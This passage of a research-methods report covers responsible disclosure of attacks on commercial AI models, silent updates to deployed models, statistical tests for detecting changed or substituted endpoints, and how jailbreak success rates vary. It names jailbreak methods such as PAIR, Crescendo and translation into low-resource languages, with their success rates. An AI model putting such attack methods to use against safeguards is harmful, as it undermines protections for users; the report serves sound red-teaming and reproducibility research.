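Supporters of NDAs and waiting periods argue that they protect users, because publishing an attack gives it to people who wouldn't have found it themselves. This is plausible for an attack that took experts months to develop, and most plausible for a prompt that unlocks instructions for a biological weapon, but less plausible for simple attacks. Other researchers independently found the flaws behind the extraction attack on OpenAI's models and the training-data leak in ChatGPT. Carlini and colleagues concluded that criminals were likely to discover such flaws whether or not anyone published them.

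Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, whereas a company that runs a commercial model can change it for every customer at once, so a wait is more likely to produce a fix. OpenAI and Google, for example, fixed the extraction flaw. Fixes for jailbreaks are less certain. OpenAI's bounty rules say that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", which is a good reason not to expect much from a 90-day wait. But Anthropic needed less than a month to train a filter against the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension.

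Even if the developer is working on a fix, delaying disclosure is justified only if users gain more from the delay than they lose by not knowing about the flaw. That depends on the flaw. Keeping a working jailbreak secret has some value because attackers could use it. A hiring model that marks down women's applications does harm without an attacker, and more applicants are rejected each month the flaw stays secret. An NDA that covers all "findings" imposes the same secrecy on both.

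A confidentiality clause can also delay a warning that would protect people. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first had to keep the software flaws they found with Mythos within their own organizations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic changed the policy in May 2026, and partners may now share findings with other security teams, regulators, software maintainers and the press if they follow responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

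The best reason to keep an NDA in force after a developer fixes a jailbreak is that the jailbreak may still work on another company's model or suggest a variant. This justifies withholding the prompt, but not the number of jailbreaks participants found or the time each one took, which are the figures customers need to judge a safeguard.

Critics argue that the same terms let developers choose which results the public sees. The contracts do give developers that power, and developers have a motive to use it because a damaging result can drive customers away. TechTarget reported a long-standing complaint among security researchers that NDAs deprive them of credit and let companies fix flaws without telling anyone.

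There is less evidence that AI developers misuse their power over publication. METR says that OpenAI's reviews did not change METR's conclusions. The widths missing from Carlini's paper are a clear case of a company withholding a result, but the omission is small and the paper acknowledges it. A serious case would be hard to detect, because a participant in a private bounty can't reveal that Anthropic refused consent to publish a particular jailbreak without revealing that the jailbreak exists.

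Developers can also influence the public record by choosing which questions to pay for. The two companies' biology bounties reward universal jailbreaks and offer nothing for a study of biased salary advice. Neither company has to suppress a critic's findings if it never accepts the critic's application. This selection probably matters more than editing because it happens before there are results to dispute.

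The argument that restrictions prevent harm is fairly strong for a short wait with a fixed end and much weaker for an open-ended right of approval. Nasr's team gave OpenAI 90 days to act without giving it a veto. A fair NDA could similarly let the company ask the researcher to remove particular prompts or trade secrets, but not block the conclusions, and the researcher would disclose in the paper that something was missing. METR included a statement of this kind in its four-company report, disclosing whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The prompt for a biological jailbreak might have to stay secret indefinitely, but the researcher could still publish the success rate and the number of attempts.

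## How often deployed models change without notice

If the university group collects half its data in May and the rest in October, it can't assume that the same system answered both times, even if every query went to the same model name. In between, the provider may have retrained the model, added a filter or moved the service to different hardware.

### Silent updates and other kinds of change

A silent update is a change that a provider makes to a deployed system without announcing it or changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts only changes that materially affect what users see. A silent update can change the model itself, for example through further training, or only the software around it, such as a safety filter, the system prompt or the routing that decides which version answers a query.

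A change made under the same model name isn't silent if the provider announces it. Over nineteen months from May 2024, DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat. It listed them in its public release notes, so researchers could date each change from them. A name that a provider moves from one version to the next is called an alias.

Substitution means serving a cheaper model than the one advertised. The main concern is with hosts, companies that run other firms' models. A host can save money by using a smaller model or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. If a host has served the cheaper model from the first day, a researcher has to compare the endpoint with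 a copy known to be genuine, because there is no change to detect.

Changing a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions it is given, can alter its behaviour within minutes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received answers from a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

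One changed answer is weak evidence of an update, because answers also vary when the model has not changed. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero removes that random choice, but some variation remains because the hardware and the number of queries it is processing at once slightly affect the calculation. The amount of variation can differ between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time when identical prompts were repeated two to four weeks later. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days.

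Withdrawal is the easiest change to notice, because queries to a retired model fail.

### What a pinned version prevents

A pinned version is a dated model version that the provider says it will keep unchanged. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's alias gpt-4o, which can be switched to a different version, with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refers to one version.

| Kind of change | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
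|---|---|
| Announced release | Yes, until the provider retires the old version |
| Alias moved to a newer version | Yes |
| Unannounced retraining | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Substitution of a cheaper model | No |
| New filter or hidden instruction | Only if the promise covers it |
| Ordinary randomness | No |
| Withdrawal | No |

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version. On Anthropic's own service, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a single fixed version whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update.

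Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on their public documentation. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a list showing which version each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a public changelog, though these recorded launches and price changes more reliably than changes in behaviour. None of the seven that ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version it used.

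No developer gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one the developer had evaluated. Replicate, which hosts models, comes closest. It identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a researcher who records the code can later confirm that the deployment hasn't changed. A researcher can also avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes as "*fixed* by definition".

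A deployed model's behaviour may change even when its weights are pinned. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same moral dilemmas in June and August 2026, using the same pinned model name and client software. At the low reasoning setting, the model wrote out some reasoning in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. With reasoning switched off, the order of the options affected its answers about half as much in August as in June, although that estimate came from only 11 matched groups of questions. A related measure of bias did not change. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care.

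The researchers found no notice of these changes and couldn't tell what had caused them. Anthropic may have kept its promise about the weights, since it says in its documentation that the software that serves a model can change and cause "minor differences". Even so, the promise would have been little help to someone counting refusals, because the count could change while the weights stayed the same.

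A pinned version is also available only for a limited time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. That is shorter than the 90 days Nasr's team gave OpenAI to fix the training-data leak, so a group that reported a flaw and waited as long before publishing could find the model already retired. A government order can remove a model even faster, as happened with Fable 5.

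Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could restore access later, but it hasn't promised to.

Cloud hosts set their own retirement dates for the models they offer. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, and kept one of Cohere's models for eleven months after Cohere retired it. A researcher who loses access to a model may therefore be able to continue on another host, but the system there may differ. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't.

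### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in deployed models in 2023 with *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and found large differences in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behaviour can change without it losing ability. The June version of GPT-4, for example, put formatting marks around its code. The study tried to run each answer exactly as the model returned it, so it counted some working programs as failures.

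The study also provides little evidence about silent updates, because it compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. Its method required thousands of queries, so it is expensive to repeat regularly. A later project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Detecting a change with log probabilities

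Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. Retraining or quantizing a model usually changes nearly all its weights, so it should slightly change the model's response to almost any prompt. They send the letter "x" and request one token (a word or word fragment), along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 log probabilities.

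The log probabilities fluctuate from one query to the next, so the researchers can't simply look for any difference. Their null hypothesis is that two sets of answers, collected at different times, come from the same distribution. They test it as follows:

1. They collect *N* answers at each time.
2. They average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from an answer, they give it the lowest log probability that the answer contains.
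3. They calculate the test statistic, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|, where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are token *i*'s averages in the first and second sets.
4. They pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets of *N*, and calculate *S* again. They repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.8 and −2.9 in May, and −0.6, −1.5 and −3.1 in October. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so *S* is 0.2. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.004 and the researcher can reject the hypothesis that nothing changed.

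The team tried the test on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. On average, it rated an altered copy as more different from the original than an unaltered copy was about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a method based on algebra questions and 67% for one that compared longer answers. The new test could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with the test would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer answers.

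A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is adequate for one comparison, but running it every hour would produce about 438 false alarms a year at an endpoint that never changed. For live monitoring, the team therefore compared each set of 24 hourly answers with the previous 24, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This stricter rule should produce few false alarms, but it probably misses small or gradual changes.

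### The 37 suspected changes

The team monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months in 2025 and collected more than 1.7 million answers. It followed each endpoint for less than three months on average, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years.

It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two were probably duplicates, because they appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the original. Of the other three, two were at Azure and one was at xAI.

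In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Nobody outside the companies therefore knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what caused them, and the test can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware.

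Another monitoring project, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), detected a change at the host Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### When providers hide log probabilities

Chauvin's team found that only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, researchers have to work from the output text alone.

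*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At zero temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to its weights. With a border input, tiny variations in the calculation decide between the tied tokens, so repeated queries return a mixture of them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one token then dominates the responses.

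The team finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then queries up to five of them 50 times each to record the original mix of answers. At every later check, it queries each of them three more times. The null hypothesis is that the set of possible answers has not changed. The simplest version of the test rejects it if a token appears in only the original samples or only the later ones.

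That version raises too many false alarms with so few samples. If a border input produces two tokens equally often, three new queries will all return the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, even if nothing has changed. In live monitoring, the team therefore averaged the results over the prompts and reported a change only when the difference from the original mixture had been small for at least four days and then large for at least four.

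The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes at eight. In one case, the host, Together AI, had disclosed in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Leshin and colleagues compare longer samples of text. At each check, their system sends 800 short queries, converts the answers into lists of numbers, measures how far they differ from an earlier set, and adds the result to the evidence from previous checks. In trials it detected a new model version, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

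### Detecting a substituted model

Other tests check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. Bruckner asks models in four languages for one-word answers, such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at answering randomly, and each has its own pattern of answers. He recorded these patterns for 165 models at an average cost of $0.21 per model. At the threshold where both error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of substitutes. With about 120 queries instead of the full set, the error rate rises to 10.6%.

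Researchers who have the weights of an open model can compare an API endpoint with their own copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) get one answer from the endpoint to each of 100 prompts and rank it among 100 answers from the genuine model to the same prompt. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test reliably detected hidden instructions that jailbroke a model, but usually missed quantization to 8 bits.

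A host could also send only some queries to a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) count the answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to give, after allowing for differences in temperature. When a host diverted 10% of queries, their test detected it with 200 queries at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test almost never detected the diversion in one setting where the replacement was the previous release of the same model.

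| Method | Cost | False alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly at GPT-4.1 prices | Unknown in live use | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| Border inputs | $2.20 a year, hourly at GPT-4.1 prices | 25% for one two-way tie and three queries, lower with several prompts | Changes lasting under four days; endpoints with no border inputs |
| Repeated text samples | 800 short queries a check | None seen in five controlled trials | Small temperature changes, at first |
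| One-word habits | About $0.21 a model | 7.3% | Models that must reason before answering |
| Ranking against a local copy | 100 queries, plus computing | Designed for 5% | Most 8-bit quantization |
| Counting surprising answers | Under $0.16 for 200 queries, plus computing | At most 6.9% at 26 ordinary endpoints | Replacement by a close relative |

The cheapest methods are good at detecting that a model has changed but not at identifying what changed, so they are best used to decide when to run a more expensive test. None of them reliably detects a new safety filter unless the test prompts trigger it, and a one-letter prompt such as "x" probably won't.

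Providers can also obstruct monitoring. In September 2025, OpenRouter requests to the GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own service still accepted requests for one. A provider that recognized the test prompts could treat them differently. Monitoring may also break a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking, either explicitly, as Cohere did, or through clauses about competing products that might cover it.

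### The chance of a change during a study

If changes arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance that an endpoint changes at least once in *t* years is 1 − exp(−*λt*). At an assumed rate of 0.5 a year, the chance over six months is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%. If a study uses three such endpoints, the chance that at least one changes in that time is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53%.

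The table replaces the assumed rate with the rates Chauvin's team observed in 2025. The last two columns apply the formula to a six-month study.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes | Changes a year | One endpoint | Three endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 67% | 96% |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 61% | 94% |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 48% | 86% |
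| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 39% | 78% |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 36% | 74% |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 33% | 70% |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 18% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 35% | 72% |

These percentages are rough because most of the rates come from a handful of events. A rate of zero doesn't mean an endpoint never changes. Even if each OpenAI endpoint changed 0.43 times a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At that rate, the chance of a change at one endpoint in six months would be 19%.

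The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because three endpoints at one provider may share hardware and change on the same day. The chance for three would then be closer to the chance for one. Some endpoints are much less stable than others. One model at Nebius appeared to change three times between August and October.

The border-input study suggests a higher rate. It found eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 a year for each endpoint, which gives a 70% chance of at least one change in six months. But the study was short and mostly covered inexpensive models.

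### Closed flagship models

The overall rate of 0.86 probably isn't a good guide to the leading closed models, which interest most researchers who attack commercial systems. The rate comes mainly from hosts that compete to run the same open-weight models cheaply, so they have a reason to keep adjusting precision, software and hardware. A developer that serves its own model may have less reason to make such changes. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one of Moonshot's models in November 2025, they detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, while the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm at nearly every check.

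OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of a change within six months is roughly one in eight for a single endpoint and one in three for at least one of three endpoints. These are the closest figures available for closed models, but they cover only endpoints that returned log probabilities, and the ten providers studied didn't include Anthropic or Google.

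The true rate could also be higher for the parts of a system that researchers attack. Monitoring the first token after "x" mostly tests the model and the machines it runs on, while a jailbreak study's results also depend on filters and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing questions while its name was pinned. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025, according to Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and went undetected for weeks.

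## What a mid-experiment change does to the result

A change halfway through an experiment can leave a researcher with a precise description of a system that never existed. Suppose a service multiplies every input *x* by a hidden weight *w*, so that its answers follow *y* = *wx*, and a researcher wants to recover *w*. In the first half of the study *w* is 2. The provider then retrains the model and *w* becomes 3. The researcher sends the same inputs in both halves and fits a single weight to all the answers by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error:

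*ŵ* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

If the squared inputs in each half add up to *S*, the top of the fraction is 2*S* + 3*S* and the bottom is 2*S*, so the estimate is 2.5. For an input of 10, the copy returns 25, while the old model returned 20 and the new one returns 30. Doubling the number of queries in each half still gives 2.5.

The copy is too high by 0.5*x* in the first half and too low by the same amount in the second, so its average error is zero and the researcher may not notice the change. Plotting the errors by date would reveal it here, but might not if the answers were noisy and the change was small.

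A change could mislead the university group differently. If the provider retrains the last layer between May and October, each half of the data lies in its own space of *h* dimensions, where *h* is the model's width. Together the two spaces can fill up to 2*h* dimensions, so a group that pooled enough answers from each half could report a width of 8,192 when the model's true width is 4,096. After light retraining, the extra dimensions might be too faint to measure. If the provider retrained only the earlier layers, the space would stay the same, so the group's result would still hold.

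### Comparing two attacks

Suppose attack A succeeds 60 times in 100 in week one, the provider hardens the system in week two, and attack B succeeds 45 times in 100 in week three. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the researcher concludes that A is better, though B faced the hardened system. The table adds two success rates that the researcher never measured, chosen to show what could have happened.

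| | Week one | Week three |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 40% (not measured) |
| Attack B | 65% (not measured) | 45% |

In this case B is better in both weeks. The researcher measured A before the hardening and B after it, and the difference between those rates has two parts:

*A*₁ − *B*₃ = (*A*₁ − *B*₁) + (*B*₁ − *B*₃)

The first bracket is the difference between the attacks, −5 points. The second is the effect of the hardening on B, 20 points. The experiment measures only their sum, 15 points.

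A larger sample measures the same sum more precisely. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 100 attempts at each attack and about 1.4 with 10,000, so the researcher would be much more confident in the wrong ranking.

Alternating the attacks solves the problem. The researcher runs A and B in pairs, in random order within each pair, so a single change can interrupt only one pair. If half the pairs run in each week, A averages 50% and B averages 55%. The 5-point difference is correct for both weeks, although neither average matches the attack's success rate in either week. A larger sample is now useful, and the researcher would need roughly 1,500 attempts at each attack to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

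Alternating the attacks is less effective if the hardening affects them unequally. A filter aimed at A might cut its success rate to 10% and barely affect B, so no single figure for the difference between them would describe both weeks. The researcher should then report each week separately, which is possible only if both attacks ran in both weeks.

### Variation without an update

Attack success rates also vary when the target stays the same. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four jailbreaking methods against five open-weight models. Changing the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, typically moved an attack's success rate by up to 20 percentage points. The spread was 50 points for one method as scored by one judge, partly because the test set had only ten prompts.

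The team used other language models to judge whether an answer was harmful. When a jailbreak needed ten harmful verdicts in a row to count as a success, instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts to attack another, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero. The rate for Crescendo, which works up to a harmful request over several turns, fell from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule when the team raised that temperature to 1.0.

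The ten-verdict rule is a stricter definition of success, so those drops don't show how much a rate would vary under one definition. The seed results are a better guide to that. But a researcher who changes the judge or its settings between week one and week three can make it look as if there was a large update.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ranking of the attacks mostly held. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals after larger changes to the procedure. On one open model, a method that rewrites the request scored 32 points higher than one that wraps it in layers of fiction. When the team limited both methods to five answers per request and cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, the rewriting method scored 50 points lower than the other.

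The scoring method mattered even more. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when the team counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% of the time when it used a language model to check whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English.

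The number of attempts also has a large effect on the reported success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Two studies of the same unchanged model could correctly report success rates of 1% and 60% if one counted single attempts and the other allowed 90.

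Less is known about this variation in commercial systems. Monteuuis and colleagues avoided jailbreaking them because it would probably have broken the providers' terms. Instead, they sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at zero temperature. Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.6's 58.5%. A change in an answer's wording doesn't necessarily change whether an attack succeeds, but a researcher who sees a success rate drop should repeat the original test several times before attributing the drop to an update.

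### Results that survive a change

If a model printed a patient's record on May 3, it had that flaw then, even if the provider later changed the model. But the researcher still has to convince readers who can no longer repeat the attack. Nasr's team could convince them because it had matched ChatGPT's output against text that anyone could look up.

Most other findings are less durable:

- A success rate describes the system only during the days of the test. This includes a rate of zero, since an attack that failed 500 times in May may work on June's version.
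- A ranking survives only if the change affected the attacks about equally.
- A cost estimate changes with the success rate. If a query costs one cent and 20% succeed, each success costs five cents on average. If hardening cuts the rate to 2%, it costs 50 cents.
- A failed replication becomes ambiguous, because either the original result was wrong or the target has improved.

An attack can stop working even if nobody defends against it specifically. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) altered ordinary photos to fool four image-recognition models that were among the best in 2015. The alterations cut the four models' accuracy from 93% to zero, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. Another model from December 2015 scored 36% on the altered photos, while one from October 2020 scored 86%.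 A team that repeated the attack on the 2020 model would find it barely worked, and might wrongly doubt the original experiment.

### The withdrawal of Codex

A developer can withdraw a target with only days' notice. On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access on Thursday to Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write code. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that the model had been in a free trial for over a year and that people used it for much more than code.

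AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* warned that hundreds of academic papers would no longer be reproducible. It counted 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and described this as an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere. However, a paper that mentions a model doesn't necessarily report experiments on it.

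OpenAI partly reversed the decision within days. A Twitter message quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* said, "We will continue to support it for researchers!" Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI promised access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure of the main Codex model on June 2, which shows that the model was still running ten weeks later.

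Some of the research could therefore still be repeated immediately after the withdrawal. But a team that was mid-experiment that week couldn't know whether OpenAI would approve its application. It could try to finish in three days, or switch to GPT-3.5, as OpenAI recommended, and end up with half its data from each model. After an announced withdrawal, unlike a silent update, the team at least knows where to divide the data.

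### Changes the researcher causes

Researchers sometimes cause the change themselves, most obviously by reporting the flaw. The prices in Carlini's paper apply to OpenAI's service as it was before the company responded to the report. A team that reports a jailbreak after 100 attempts and then makes another 100 may be measuring the developer's fix in the second set.

If the team finishes collecting data before it reports the flaw, the result is cleaner but users are exposed for longer. For a serious flaw, it would be better to report early and treat the report date as the end of the experiment. Later queries can form a separate, useful study of whether the fix works.

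Queries can also change the target. If the provider trains on customers' conversations, a thousand jailbreak prompts may become training examples of what to refuse. A monitoring system may react much sooner by flagging the account and applying stricter filters to it. Alternating attacks A and B doesn't prevent this, because A's prompts may trigger the filter that then blocks B. The researcher can check for this by asking a colleague to run B alone from their own account. If B does much better there, A has probably affected the comparison.

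In a poisoning attack the researcher changes the target on purpose, which makes other changes particularly hard to detect.

### Fawkes and Microsoft's face recognition

Fawkes, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2020, makes tiny changes to people's photos before they post them online. A face-recognition model trained on the altered photos learns misleading features and should then fail to recognize the person in an unaltered picture. Its developers reported 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. According to NDTV, the experiment used 50 images.

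In 2021 Fawkes briefly stopped working on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images that we had generated", said Emily Wenger, one of the developers, in Heaven's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* (2021). "We don't know what happened," she added. The article suggested that Microsoft might have changed its algorithm. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says the developers reported evidence that Microsoft had trained its model against Fawkes. The developers updated the tool, and it worked on Azure again.

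Microsoft could easily have trained its model to resist Fawkes, because anyone could download the tool and use it to make training examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with their own model. Before the extra training, the model misidentified people who used Fawkes or a similar tool 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it recognized users of these tools about as well as everyone else. Microsoft might also have installed a better model without considering Fawkes. The updated version of Fawkes already failed against a face-recognition model that other researchers had released a month earlier.

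But some evidence suggests that the first version of Fawkes never worked as well as its developers believed. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, tested it on celebrity photos. Azure still recognized people in 74.2% of the test photos, and Amazon's service in 77.5%. A change at Microsoft can't explain the result at Amazon. The team was presenting a competing tool and so had a reason to find faults, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their tests, the first version substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one its developers had designed it to fool.

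A weak first version of the tool could explain other teams' worse results, but not why images that had fooled Azure stopped doing so. Wenger's account suggests that something changed at Microsoft, though nobody has published before-and-after figures or established the cause. Microsoft's service updates its model on the photos that customers upload, so tests by the tool's developers may have contributed to the change. The developers could have learned more by sending the same altered and unaltered photos to all three companies every month. A sudden rise in recognition of the altered photos at Microsoft alone would have pointed to a change there.

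A change at any later date was enough to defeat Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that because people can't alter a photo again after a company has copied it, the contest isn't the "cat-and-mouse arms race" that Wenger called it. The second version of Fawkes, used alone, fooled one model every time, but when the researchers protected half of a person's photos with the first version and half with the second, that model made errors only 6% of the time.

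### Remedies and their price

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Stops announced releases from replacing the model | Filters may still change, and the version eventually retires |
| Repeated control queries | Show whether the target changed, and roughly when | Extra queries, and small sets detect only large changes |
| Time-stamped logs | Let the researcher divide the data at a known change | Storage, and a record a company could use in a lawsuit |
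| Interleaving | Stops a change from favouring one attack | Both attacks must be ready before the study begins |
| Short collection window | Makes a change during the study less likely | Heavier traffic, and results from only one period |
| Replication on an open model | Gives other researchers a target that stays the same | The open model lacks the commercial system's filters |

Pinned versions last longer than they used to. In 2023 OpenAI maintained them for three months, according to AI Snake Oil. The version of GPT-5.1 dated November 13, 2025 will shut down on April 1, 2027, and OpenAI gave six months' notice. The nearly seventeen months between those dates are enough for most experiments but may be too short for another team to read the published paper and repeat the work. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, will shut down on the same day, just over a year after the date in its name.

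Control queries should resemble the attack, because a harmless prompt may never reach the filter that changed. Suppose a researcher runs the same 50 jailbreak attempts at the beginning and end of the study, and the number of successes falls from 30 to 20. That drop of 20 percentage points barely exceeds the margin of error of about 19, so it only just counts as evidence of a change. With 50 attempts, the researcher would probably miss a 10-point drop, which could easily reverse a close ranking. A careful researcher would also run the log-probability test, which is far more sensitive to changes in the model itself.

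A useful log records the exact time, model name, settings, prompt and answer for every query. Many researchers don't report even the basics. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles. Eight didn't name the model they used, and only 29 gave its temperature. The paper rated five of 69 studies fit for reproduction, partly reproduced two of them and couldn't reproduce the other three. The causes included retired models, missing instructions and code that didn't run. Better records would at least identify a retired model, though they wouldn't make it available again.

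Shortening an experiment from six months to one week cuts the chance of a change at one endpoint from about 35% to under 2%, at the average rate Chauvin's team observed. But a researcher who sends six months' worth of jailbreaks in a week is more likely to exceed a rate limit or get banned. The week may also be unusual, for example because a temporary bug is degrading the model's answers.

The easiest remedies are interleaving and logging, which need hardly any extra queries. Any study that compares attacks on a live service should use both. Replication on an open model takes more work but helps explain the results. If attack B beats attack A on the open model but loses on the commercial one, the researcher can check whether the commercial filters, the model or a change during the study is responsible.

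### Whether a live service can stand still

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image-recognition models and made recommendations for such research in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They strongly advise testing attacks on real services, in "solid, i.e., non-evolving, setups", but acknowledge that commercial targets change and that their owners hide information about them. Some measurements may be impossible, such as how accurately the copy performs the original's task.

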